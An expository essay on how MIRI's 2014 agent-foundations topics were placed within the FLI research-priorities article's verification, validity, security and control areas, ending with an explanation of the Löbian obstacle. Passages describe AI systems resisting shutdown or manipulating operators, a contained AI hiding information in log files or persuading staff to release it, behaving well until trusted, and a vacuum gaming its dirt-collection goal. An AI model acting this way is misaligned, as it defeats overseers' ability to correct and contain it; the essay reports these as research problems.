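# How agent-foundations problems were fitted into verification, validity, security and control in 2015

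## What were the two research agendas, and how did each divide the problem?

Some research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns machines that do not exist yet, which would be more capable than people but which people would still need to rely on. Two documents from the months around New Year 2015 set out what such research could start on at once. In December 2014, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described six theoretical topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. This report is referred to here as the MIRI agenda. Weeks later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, circulated a much wider list of research priorities with an open letter. *AI Magazine* published the finished list, by Russell, Dewey and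 Tegmark (2015), as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, referred to here as the priorities article.

MIRI later called its agenda "agent foundations", meaning theoretical research on how an idealised agent should reason, decide and pursue goals. Russell and colleagues used four headings that computer scientists already knew (verification, validity, security and control) and placed MIRI's topics within them.

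### The organisations, the conference and the letter

MIRI works on technical obstacles to designing beneficial smarter-than-human AI (Soares, *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, 2015). It began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and changed its name to reflect a focus on AI research rather than futurism in general (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). MIRI received $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014 and had four full-time technical researchers by March 2015, up from one at the beginning of 2014 (MIRI, *2014 review*, 2015). The organisation had several open problems and hardly anyone to work on them, so most of its research effort in 2014 went into attracting people and teaching them the material. It wrote an agenda mainly so that newcomers could see what the researchers were doing and why.

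FLI was younger still. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Its launch event was at MIT in May of that year, according to Future of Life Institute's *Our history*. FLI says volunteers ran it at first, with Krakovna as coordinator. MIRI said that it defined open problems and worked on them, while FLI and similar groups in Oxford and Cambridge dealt with the public, grantmakers and policymakers, though it acknowledged in a footnote that the real division was messier. The two organisations also shared supporters. Tallinn, a founder of Skype, was one of three donors who provided the $200,000 in matching funds for MIRI's summer 2014 fundraiser.

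From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded the press and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They wanted leading AI builders to talk candidly with economists, lawyers and ethicists about which research to encourage. The scientific committee included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Sessions covered the economy, the law, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve themselves at a growing pace. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on the panel for that last session, and Soares, Luke Muehlhauser (then MIRI's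 executive director) and Katja Grace also attended the conference. The published programme doesn't contain the words verification, validity, security or control, so the four headings probably came from the people who drafted the priorities, not from how the conference divided its subject.

FLI released the letter a week later. Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. On the same day, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, said the signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The printed priorities article gives the total as nearly 7,000. The text that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) posted afterwards gives "over 8,000", and the counter on FLI's website has since reached 11,251. Five people from MIRI signed, including Soares and Fallenstein.

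The letter that all those people signed, which FLI hosts as Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), makes a general recommendation for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". It leaves the examples to an attached document, so signing it did not mean endorsing any particular technical problem. The attachment exists in a version of 23 January, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) (the January draft). FLI also produced a longer companion text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (the survey). Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah contributed heavily to the initial version of the priorities, and Muehlhauser was among the many who commented. MIRI's influence is clear in the bibliography of the finished article, which includes the MIRI agenda and all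 six papers MIRI had written to support it.

Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, attributes the continued growth of interest in AI safety during 2015 to the conference and to the response to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI took this growth as a sign that it could afford to hire faster.

### Agents, utility functions, specifications and proofs

Both documents rely on a few ideas from computer science. Russell and colleagues define an agent as a system that perceives and acts in some environment. A self-driving car is an agent because it perceives through cameras and acts by steering and braking. A chess program is also an agent, and its environment is just the board and the opponent. Most sophisticated agents contain a world model, an internal description of the environment that the agent can use to predict the likely results of an action.

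To pursue a goal, an agent needs some way of ranking outcomes. A utility function does this by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent weighs each number by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, with a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time (utility 10) and a 10 per cent chance of arriving too late to be of use (utility 0), or a back road that always gets it there slightly late (utility 8). The main road scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and the back road scores 8, so the robot takes the main road. Nothing in the calculation concerns pedestrians. If the designers want the robot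 to care about them, they have to put them into U.

A formal specification is a statement, in mathematical language, of what a program must do. For a program that sorts lists of numbers, it might require that, for every input list, the output contains exactly the same numbers, with no number followed by a smaller one. Testing can confirm this only for the lists tried, while a proof covers every possible list because it derives the specification logically from the program's text. Programmers have produced such proofs for sizable software. The priorities article gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost part of an operating system, on which all other software depends), which researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

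A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program left out the clause about "exactly the same numbers", a useless program that always returns an empty list could be proved correct, since an empty list contains nothing out of order.

### Three challenges and six topics

Soares and Fallenstein began by asking what the builders of a smarter-than-human system would have to get right. They identified three challenges, which MIRI repeated in its announcement of 23 December 2014, *Our new technical research agenda overview*: the builders must create an agent that reliably pursues its goals, formally specify beneficial goals, and ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since the initial version will certainly contain mistakes. The agenda describes a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals as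 "aligned with human interests", or just "aligned".

The six topics belong to these challenges as follows.

| Challenge | Topic | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent designs | Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about the world, and pursue goals in it, when the agent is itself a part of that world? |
| Highly reliable agent designs | Decision theory | Given an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences, which of the available actions is best? |
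| Highly reliable agent designs | Logical uncertainty | How should a reasoner treat statements that follow from what it already knows, when it lacks the computing power to derive them? |
| Highly reliable agent designs | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about an agent smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot compute in advance? |
| Error-tolerant agent designs | Corrigibility | What sort of reasoning lets operators correct an agent or shut it down, without giving the agent incentives to resist or manipulate them? |
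| Value learning | Value learning | How can a system learn what to pursue, when nobody can write its goals out in full? |

In a revised text of the agenda, which already cites reports from 2015, Soares and Fallenstein state fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. Eight of the technical problems fall under highly reliable agent designs, two for each of its four topics. Error tolerance and value learning have three each. Value learning also includes the philosophical problem of what to do when one is unsure what is right.

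Soares and Fallenstein address why reliable design needs more theory than the formula for expected utility. Even with the preferences written down as a utility function, computing the expected utility of putting an agent into the world requires a list of possible worlds, a probability for each, a list of the actions open to the agent, and an account of what would happen if the agent took any one of them. These are reasonable to assume for a chess program, which stands outside its board, but hard to define for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and is computed by it. The facts to be predicted then include the agent's own program and the fact that it will take one action and none of the others. Realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty all begin from gaps of this kind. Vingean reflection adds the case in which an agent builds its successor.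 It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

The agenda contains no mathematics for making today's programs safe. It leaves out ordinary program verification because an active community was already working on it. The wording changed on how much a builder needs the theory that the agenda does include. The text quoted in the December announcement calls a solid theoretical understanding of why one may be confident in a system "necessary", while the revised text calls it "important".

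### Four areas, near and far

Russell and colleagues addressed a wider readership and covered more ground. The short-term half of the priorities article has three parts. One covers the economic effects of AI, such as which jobs will disappear and when. Another covers law and ethics, including privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving car accidents. Only the part on computer science is divided into verification, validity, security and control, and the article explicitly ties each of these areas to one way an AI system can fail to perform as its builders wanted.

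- Verification means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers asked for. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity means making sure that a system does nothing unwanted even though it meets every formal requirement. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security means stopping unauthorised parties from manipulating the system on purpose.
- Control means keeping people meaningfully in charge of a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

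In the short term these are recognisably engineering subjects. Under verification, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses seL4 and the hope of proving facts about separate modules of an agent and combining them into a guarantee for the whole. It relaxes the definition of verification a little here to include methods that yield "high confidence" as well as proof. It also names the main way in which AI differs from older software. A programmer can define correctness for a conventional program relative to a fixed, known machine, but robots act in surroundings that their designers know only in part, and a learning system changes after deployment. Statistical learning theory does provide bounds on how often a trained system will be wrong by more than a given amount, but those bounds mostly hold in unrealistically simple settings and require enormous amounts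 of data even there.

The short-term discussion of validity is mainly about what "good behaviour" means in a given application, and whether a machine could compute it fast enough to act on it. The security section covers hardened hardware and software, and the use of machine learning to detect intruders or analyse malicious code. The control problems involve vehicles and weapons, and include how an automated car should hand the wheel back to its driver and which decisions a human–machine team should leave to the human.

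The long-term half drops the economics and law headings and returns to the same four areas, supposing that AI researchers might one day build systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. The paper acknowledges that estimates of the chance of success vary widely, but says few people would argue with great confidence that it is negligible. It argues that a non-negligible chance justifies spending money on this research, just as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. As a warning against confident dismissals, it notes that Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

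Some of the four areas involve different problems in the short and long term. Security in the short term means keeping attackers out, but in the long term it also means confining AI systems that might do harm in freer surroundings, using "containers". Control in the short term concerns whether a person or the machine is in charge. The long-term problem is that a capable system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off before the task is done. All six of MIRI's topics are in the article's long-term half.

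MIRI's agenda divides the problem by what a builder would need to achieve, while the four areas divide it by what could go wrong with a system somebody has built. The four areas apply to a drone or a trading program as readily as to a superintelligence. Security has no counterpart among MIRI's three challenges, although Soares and Fallenstein mention containment in passing as another possible safeguard against human error.

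### The verification theorem and the vacuum cleaner

Russell and colleagues explain the border between verification and validity with a scheme. A verification theorem for an agent design has the form

*if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.*

Here φ (phi) might state that the robot's sensors work and that the floor has no stairs, and ψ (psi) that the robot never falls and finishes within the hour. Verification means proving that if φ holds, then ψ holds. There are two ways a verified agent can still fail to be beneficial.

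In the real world, φ may be false. A cleaning robot might come with a proof that it will cover the whole floor within an hour, provided that the furniture stays where it is. If someone moves a chair, the robot could spend the hour circling in a corner. The theorem would still be true, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true whatever happens. Checking the proof would therefore not have revealed the problem.

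Alternatively, the agent does satisfy ψ, but people dislike the result. The article borrows a textbook example from Russell and Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its dirt container. In a room with 100 grams of dirt on the floor, the robot collects 100 grams if it cleans once and stops. If it keeps emptying the container onto the floor and cleaning again, its total reaches 200 grams after two rounds and 1,000 after ten. An agent that maximises dirt collected will therefore dump and clean the same dirt until its battery runs out, even though each dump leaves the floor as dirty as it was at the start.

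The dumping robot satisfies the formal requirement "collect the greatest possible amount of dirt in the time available", so a perfect verifier would pass it. The verifier would reject the robot the owner wanted, which cleans once and then stands still, because that robot violates the requirement.

The article's remedy is to state the requirement in terms of how clean the floor is. If the designers measure the dirt on the floor every minute and require the sum of those measurements to be as small as possible, each dumping counts against the robot, so it no longer gains by repeating the loop.

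Russell and colleagues observe that undesirable behaviour can satisfy ψ either because the requirement ψ is wrong or because ψ would have been harmless only if the assumption φ had held. Their example illustrates a wrong ψ, but it would become a failure of φ if the designers had written down the assumption that dirt reaches the floor only from outside, at a rate the robot cannot influence. Under that assumption, the robot could collect dirt only by making the floor cleaner, and the original instruction would do no damage. The assumption is false because the robot can empty its container onto the floor. The same behaviour can therefore be blamed on the requirement or the assumption, depending on what the designers wrote down.

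No proof can settle whether ψ is the right requirement. Proving that satisfying ψ leads to beneficial behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "beneficial". None exists, and if one did, the designers could have used it as ψ. Russell and colleagues add that this is an old difficulty in software engineering, where writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

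The other two areas also fit this scheme, though the authors do not say so explicitly. Security deals with attackers who try to make φ false, for instance by feeding the system inputs that its designers assumed would never occur. The authors do note, under security, that verification is only as strong as the assumptions behind the specification. Control applies when φ or ψ has turned out to be wrong and the machine is already running. Validity therefore covers every way a correct proof can fail to produce a good result, apart from sabotage, and it includes four of MIRI's six topics.

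## Where did each MIRI problem end up, and how did it get there?

Four of MIRI's six topics went under validity, one under verification, one under control and none under security. Russell and colleagues cite each of MIRI's six supporting papers beside a short description of its problem, so these placements are easy to check. The titles below come from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's web page for the agenda under its later title. Soares wrote or co-wrote all six papers, and Fallenstein co-wrote four.

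| MIRI topic | Supporting MIRI paper | Place in the article's long-term half | Words used there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vingean reflection | *Vingean Reflection* | Verification, second paragraph | "systems that modify, extend, or improve themselves" |
| Realistic world-models | *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* | Validity, third paragraph | "how agents that are embedded in their environments should reason" |
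| Decision theory | *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* | Validity, third paragraph | "correlations between AI systems' behaviors and those of their environments or of other agents" |
| Logical uncertainty | *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* | Validity, third paragraph | "uncertainty over logical consequences of beliefs or other deterministic computations" |
| Value learning | *The Value Learning Problem* | Validity, fourth paragraph | "systems that can learn or acquire values at runtime" |
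| Corrigibility | *Corrigibility* | Control, second paragraph | "corrigible systems" |

One sentence in the third paragraph on validity covers realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty. It starts with reasoning under limited computing resources, which isn't on MIRI's list, and cites a 1987 paper by Eric Horvitz and a 1995 paper by Russell and Devika Subramanian on that topic. An AI researcher reading the sentence in 2015 would have seen two familiar names first, and then MIRI's problems as further items in an established line of work. Only three of the paragraph's twelve references are MIRI reports. Most of the other nine are by computer scientists and game theorists who had reached similar questions independently. One of the nine is an honours thesis by Daniel Hintze, which the article credits to Arizona State University, although Soares and Fallenstein list the same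 title as a MIRI publication.

Russell and colleagues add that these topics "appear deeply linked" and may be worth studying together. MIRI agreed that the topics were linked but would have included Vingean reflection among them. Soares and Fallenstein treated Vingean reflection as an especially demanding case of reasoning under logical uncertainty, because an agent judging a smarter successor has to draw conclusions about computations it can't carry out. The priorities article puts Vingean reflection and logical uncertainty in different areas, with no cross-reference between them.

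The verification section also has a passage that comes close to MIRI's work without citing it. In the third paragraph, Russell and colleagues call for a general theory that connects what a system is supposed to do with "physical states of affairs". A program's specification describes inputs and outputs, but the computer running it is a physical object with many other effects on its surroundings. MIRI approached this from the agent's side, under realistic world-models, by asking how an agent should reason about a world that contains its own hardware. Russell and colleagues put the theory under verification because they wanted to make formal proofs apply to physical machines.

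The third paragraph on control proposes "domestic" goals, meaning goals of limited scope, as a possible way to keep a system from acquiring ever more resources. The article cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for this idea, not MIRI, but MIRI's agenda includes a similar open problem called "domesticity", which is how to give an agent a safe incentive to have little impact on the world. Soares and Fallenstein discussed domesticity alongside corrigibility, as protection against programmers' mistakes, and the article also discusses the two ideas close together.

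### What security received

The long-term passage on security doesn't cite MIRI. For its main proposal, "containers", it cites Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Russell and colleagues recommend containers particularly in case the problems of validity and control remain unsolved. They describe the task as defence against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outsiders. This stretches their definition of security as protection from unauthorised parties, because the contained AI system is now a possible attacker.

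Soares and Fallenstein mention containment only in passing and doubt that it can be relied on. They describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program's design instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have thought to block the tracks, because they had not been recognized as a possible radio. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a superintelligent system with an incentive to escape would be hard to contain, and that researchers should learn to build systems without that incentive.

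*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* expands the discussion of containment to more than three pages, with subsections on software, hardware and the people in charge, who might be talked into letting the system out. The proposed projects are often very concrete, such as finding out whether an AI system could hide information in its log files by mixing in special control characters, or designing a login that requires two people, both verifiably human. The survey treats containment as more than a fallback, since it recommends safeguards during testing even where validity and control seem to have been dealt with. It nevertheless suggests that being able to inspect a system's thinking might matter more than the container, because a system with alien goals could behave well in containment until someone trusted it enough to deploy it.

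### Which of MIRI's names survived

The main text of the printed article uses only one of MIRI's topic names, "corrigible", for a research problem. Russell and colleagues italicize the word and explain it where it appears. The text also mentions "decision theory", but as an existing mathematical tool alongside logic and probability. "Vingean reflection", "logical uncertainty", "realistic world-models" and "value learning" appear only in the reference list, in the titles of MIRI's papers.

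The article never uses the term "ontological crisis" or any form of the word "ontology". An ontological crisis is the difficulty that arises when an agent's goals refer to things in a world model that the agent later replaces. The article does cite *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, which covers ontology identification, or how to find the things in a world model that a goal refers to. But the text beside the citation describes only the paper's other problem, that of agents embedded in their environments.

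The main text mentions MIRI once, at the very end of the passage on control. After discussing the intelligence explosion, the article suggests that future research "could extend or critique existing approaches" begun by groups such as MIRI. Only the references show that MIRI had written about self-modifying systems, embedded agents and shutdown.

The survey uses much more of the original vocabulary. "Ontological crisis" and "the so-called Löbian obstacle" both appear, as does "naturalized induction", MIRI's term for how an agent should learn about a world it is part of. One subsection is titled "Corrigibility and Domesticity". The texts probably differ because they were for different readers. The survey was meant to draw proposals from people who might work on these exact problems, while the article had to make sense to any AI researcher who picked up the magazine.

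### Who drafted the priorities, and when

None of the authors was from MIRI. Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, Dewey held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark was a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The January draft has no names under its title. According to a footnote, Russell and colleagues drafted "the initial version", with major input from Kramár and Mallah. Mallah later wrote a new breakdown of the field for FLI, which he last edited in January 2017.

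The footnote thanks seventeen other people for their feedback, and Muehlhauser is the only one from MIRI. The printed article adds only Meia Chita-Tegmark of FLI to the list. The survey thanks Soares and MIRI for the technical agenda, Muehlhauser for a list of strategic research projects, and the MIRIxOxford research workshop for analysing and expanding the agenda. It also thanks Soares and Yudkowsky, among others, for suggestions. Whoever chose the four areas, MIRI's researchers had a larger acknowledged part in the survey's long list of questions than in the short text that accompanied the letter.

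Work on the priorities had begun before MIRI released its agenda. One web reference in the January draft has an access date of 27 November 2014, nearly four weeks before MIRI announced the agenda on 23 December. The people compiling the bibliography may have seen MIRI's papers before their release or added them in the weeks afterwards. The draft is marked "last updated" 23 January 2015, twelve days after the open letter came out, so the first signatories may have read slightly different wording.

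FLI's web page for *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives 25 January 2016 as the date of first publication, but the text is almost certainly about a year older, probably from the first weeks of 2015. One of its references has the access date January 2015. The introduction encourages "potential grantees" to approach FLI with topics the compilers hadn't thought of, and describes the list as at an early stage. The strongest evidence is that the survey agrees with the January draft in several places where the printed article of late 2015 has new wording. The 2016 date may be when FLI posted this page.

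MIRI continued to present the problems in its own way while FLI used the four areas. On 18 March 2015 FLI published a guest post on its website, *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015), which introduces corrigibility and value learning by those names and doesn't group any of the problems under the four areas. (The page credits Soares, though its introduction presents Muehlhauser as the writer.) FLI evidently didn't expect MIRI to adopt its headings.

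### How the three texts differ

No MIRI topic changed area between the January draft and the printed article. The long-term passages on verification have nearly identical wording in both texts and in the survey. Most of the differences relevant to MIRI's work are in the passages on validity.

| Passage | Survey | January draft | Printed article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the foundations of reasoning matter | Ignorance risks "the collapse of shaky foundations" | Solutions may make very capable systems "much more reliable and predictable" | Same as January |
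| Start of the paragraph on learned concepts | "Reliable generalization of concepts" | "Strong guarantees for machine learning methods" | Same as January |
| Sources for logical uncertainty | MIRI's paper and a website on probabilistic numerics | Same as survey | MIRI's paper alone |
| Whose preferences a system infers by observation | Another actor, "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself" | Same as survey | A "rational or nearly rational actor" |
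| Why a literal version of the law would be a poor utility function | Lawmakers assume that the law will be applied flexibly | Same as survey | Adds that the people applying it already have values that machines may lack |
| Ending | Questions about policy and collaboration | Hope for AI that is "aligned with human interests" | A rejection of the label "anti-AI" |

The first row matters most for how readers would understand MIRI's theoretical topics. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives two reasons not to build a powerful system without thoroughly understanding these problems. The builders would lack tools that could have made the system more reliable, and the foundations they built on could collapse. The other two texts keep only the first reason, so a reader of the printed article could easily think the theory would be a worthwhile improvement to systems that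 would work well enough without it.

Soares and Fallenstein had argued something much closer to the survey's warning. They thought that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce a superintelligent system, but that such a system was unlikely to be aligned with human interests. On this view, the danger arises because capable systems can be built without the theory.

The milder wording was in place by 23 January 2015, so it wasn't a late concession to the editors of *AI Magazine*. The survey's stronger sentence probably comes from an even earlier draft of the priorities, judging by the paragraph before it. In all three texts that paragraph begins with a topic "we highlighted for short-term validity research". In the survey the topic is the reliable generalisation of concepts, and the rest of the paragraph discusses whether a concept learned in one setting will still work in a radically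 different one. Russell and colleagues' January draft has "strong guarantees for machine learning methods" instead, which fits the rest of the paragraph less well and looks like a substitution.

None of the three texts highlights either topic under short-term validity. The January draft discusses strong statements about the performance of learning algorithms, but under short-term verification. The drafters seem to have moved or cut material without correcting the cross-reference, and the survey seems to be based on a copy they had not yet revised. If so, somebody softened the sentence about foundations during the first weeks of 2015. Because no earlier draft is available, it is also possible that the survey made the sentence stronger.

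The description of logical uncertainty contains the slightly odd phrase "or other deterministic computations" because an earlier version also cited work on probabilistic numerics. That field addresses a more practical problem related to MIRI's: how to estimate the answer to a long numerical calculation, with a stated degree of uncertainty, before or instead of computing it exactly. The printed article keeps the phrase but drops the reference, which leaves MIRI's report as the only source for logical uncertainty. It also drops a suggestion, under short-term verification, to extend work on Bayesian quadrature, a probabilistic-numerics method for estimating integrals. These cuts removed logical uncertainty's clearest connection to techniques that working programmers might have used.

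The changes in two other rows bear on value learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998, a system infers what someone wants from what they do. The January draft describes that person as a reinforcement learner, someone who learns from rewards and punishments. In the printed version, the person only has to act more or less rationally. According to the new clause about the law, flexible interpretation works among people because they "presumably, already embody the background value systems" that an artificial agent might not have. Both changes make the passage more accurate, and the second also brings it closer to MIRI's argument that a goal such as "cure cancer" depends on a great deal of unwritten, shared human knowledge.

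The January draft closes with MIRI's phrase "aligned with human interests", but Russell and colleagues removed it from the printed conclusion and used the space to answer critics who had called their concerns "anti-AI". The word "aligning" remains in the passage on value learning, in quotation marks.

### Goal stability in the survey

The survey also groups several of MIRI's problems in a way that neither the January draft nor the printed article does. Under validity, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* has a subsection called "Ensuring goal stability". It supposes that programmers have already given an AI system good goals, and asks whether the system will keep them while it improves itself. The compilers think there is a plausible reason to expect so. A person who knew that a brain implant would raise their IQ but make them want to kill their loved ones would presumably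 refuse it, and an AI system might refuse a change to its goals on similar grounds. But they doubt that this holds in general, and propose six lines of research:

1. Self-trusting agents, which can make correct decisions about modifying themselves without running into the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a formal system has in trusting another as strong as itself.
2. Agent designs that give assurance that a system won't deliberately change its goals or create a more powerful agent with different ones.
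3. Evidence from people, such as whether children keep their values as their abilities grow. The compilers note that hardly anyone now cares about the will of Zeus, but wonder whether such cases reveal much about AI.
4. Ontological crises.
5. A decision theory that an agent would still endorse after reflecting on it. The compilers say that the usual causal theory, which ranks actions by their effects, generally fails this test.
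6. "Ensemble stability", or whether an agent that balances several goals or ethical systems can ensure that its successors respect all of them.

Three of the four topics that MIRI had placed under highly reliable agent designs are here: Vingean reflection, realistic world-models and decision theory. MIRI had grouped them because an agent needs all of them to pursue any goal reliably in the real world, whether or not it modifies itself. The survey groups them around self-improvement, which gives ontological crises and decision theory a narrower purpose than they had in MIRI's agenda but makes the connections between topics easier to see. For example, the entry on decision theory includes the question of whether a good theory would also help with ontological crises and naturalised induction, which the printed article leaves out for lack of space.

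Several problems also appear twice, because the compilers kept the general paragraphs they shared with the January draft. Decision theory and realistic world-models each appear in the paragraph on the foundations of reasoning and again under goal stability, both within validity. Value learning appears in the general discussion of validity and in a separate subsection on ethics. Vingean reflection is the only topic that appears in two areas. The compilers cite MIRI's paper on it in support of the verification passage about self-modifying systems, and again under validity for self-trusting agents.

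## Is trusting a smarter successor a verification problem?

Vingean reflection is the only MIRI topic that Russell and colleagues put under verification. It starts from Soares and Fallenstein's view that people would probably build a generally intelligent system that then improved itself or built something smarter, rather than design a superintelligent system directly. The safety of the final system would then depend on how well the first one reasoned about its successors.

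Soares and Fallenstein compare verifying a "smart" military drone with verifying an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Engineers could use existing verification tools to make sure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Checking the general is a different problem, because it can come up with strategies that the checker never thought of. An agent has this same problem whenever it builds a smarter agent.

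In the supporting paper, *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares concede that no special theory would be needed if the first system reasoned at least as well as a team of human AI researchers in every domain, because its designs would then be at least as safe as the team's. They worry about a system that reasons well in most cases, and they want to check its reasoning when it designs a successor, because a mistake there would carry over into everything built afterwards.

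### Why the parent cannot check every move

Backward induction is a standard way to plan several steps ahead. The planner finds the best action for every situation that could arise at the last step, uses those answers to find the best actions at the step before, and so on back to the present. This works well for noughts and crosses, but a parent agent that used it on a successor would have to compute, before building the successor, exactly what it would do in every possible situation. A parent that could do this would already choose as well as the successor, so the successor wouldn't be smarter in any useful sense.

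In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the observation that an agent has to reason abstractly about a smarter successor the "Vingean principle". The usual formula for expected utility doesn't help with this, because an agent that literally maximises expected utility already reasons perfectly. It can collect more information about the world, but it can't improve its reasoning.

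People can reason abstractly in this way. Fallenstein and Soares cite Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves in their heads, because that would have required them to play world-class chess themselves. But they knew from the code that its moves were aimed at winning.

MIRI modelled such knowledge as formal proof. The agent in the model takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a precedent, a program with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for a replacement program, together with a proof that the replacement will achieve higher utility. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents only have to prove that a fixed condition will hold, so they are not utility maximisers.

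Fallenstein and Soares considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning, but they didn't claim that real machines would work this way. Engineers already use formal logic when they need very high reliability, for example in autopilot software, and a machine might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can apply. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so any theory T that includes PA can express claims about what T proves. The notation □A stands for the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". The sentence "T is consistent" is then written ¬□(0 = 1), meaning "T does not prove that 0 equals 1".

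*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:* if T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

*Löb's theorem:* if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The sentence □A → A means "if T proves A, then A is true". T is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, exactly when □A → A holds for every sentence A. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves □A → A only when it already proves A, in which case □A → A adds nothing. Gödel's theorem is the special case where A is "0 = 1", because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that T is consistent.

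*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) gives a very short proof that if a theory T proves its own soundness, T is inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence γ that T proves equivalent to ¬□γ, so γ in effect means "T does not prove this sentence".

1. By the construction of γ, T proves □γ → ¬γ.
2. By the assumption of soundness, T proves □γ → γ.
3. From these two, T proves ¬□γ.
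4. Since ¬□γ is equivalent to γ, T proves γ.
5. Whenever T proves a sentence, it can also prove that it does, so T proves □γ. This contradicts line 3.

The proof of Löb's theorem is similar but uses a sentence L equivalent to □L → A, or "if T proves this sentence, then A". Suppose that T proves □A → A. T can show that any proof of L would lead to proofs of □L → A and □L, and hence to a proof of A. So T proves □L → □A and, by the supposition, □L → A. That last sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T therefore proves □L, and combining this with □L → A gives A.

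### The Löbian obstacle, step by step

Suppose a parent and its successor both reason in T and take an action only if T proves that it leads to G. G is the condition the designers care about, such as "no disaster happens". For any action *a*, Safe(*a*) is the sentence "if the successor does *a*, then G".

1. Before building the successor, the parent must prove "if I build it, then G".
2. The parent can't compute which action the successor will choose, so its proof has to work for whatever action *a* that turns out to be.
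3. The parent can read the successor's program, and can therefore prove that the successor does *a* only if □Safe(*a*).
4. Suppose, then, that the successor does *a*. It follows that □Safe(*a*).
5. To conclude G, the parent needs Safe(*a*) itself, so it needs □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*).
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions where it already proves Safe(*a*) directly.

The parent would have to prove separately that each action the successor might take is safe, which step 2 was meant to avoid. It therefore can't approve the successor, even though the successor follows the parent's own rule. The same problem arises if the successor is no smarter than the parent, or even an exact copy. The parent also couldn't approve its own continued operation if it needed a proof to keep itself running.

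*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), written after a MIRI workshop on reflection in logic in December 2013, describes some more everyday versions of the problem. In one, a machine M is allowed to act once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. M can't act until it has fetched the proof and checked it line by line, even though it can already predict the result. In another version, M has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is far too long to write out.

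Both are easy to repair by letting M act on □A as well as on A. Weaver then gives two cases that this repair doesn't cover. M might prove "A or □A" but be unable to prove either half. Or M might prove that T proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, but be unable to prove "A(*n*) for every *n*".

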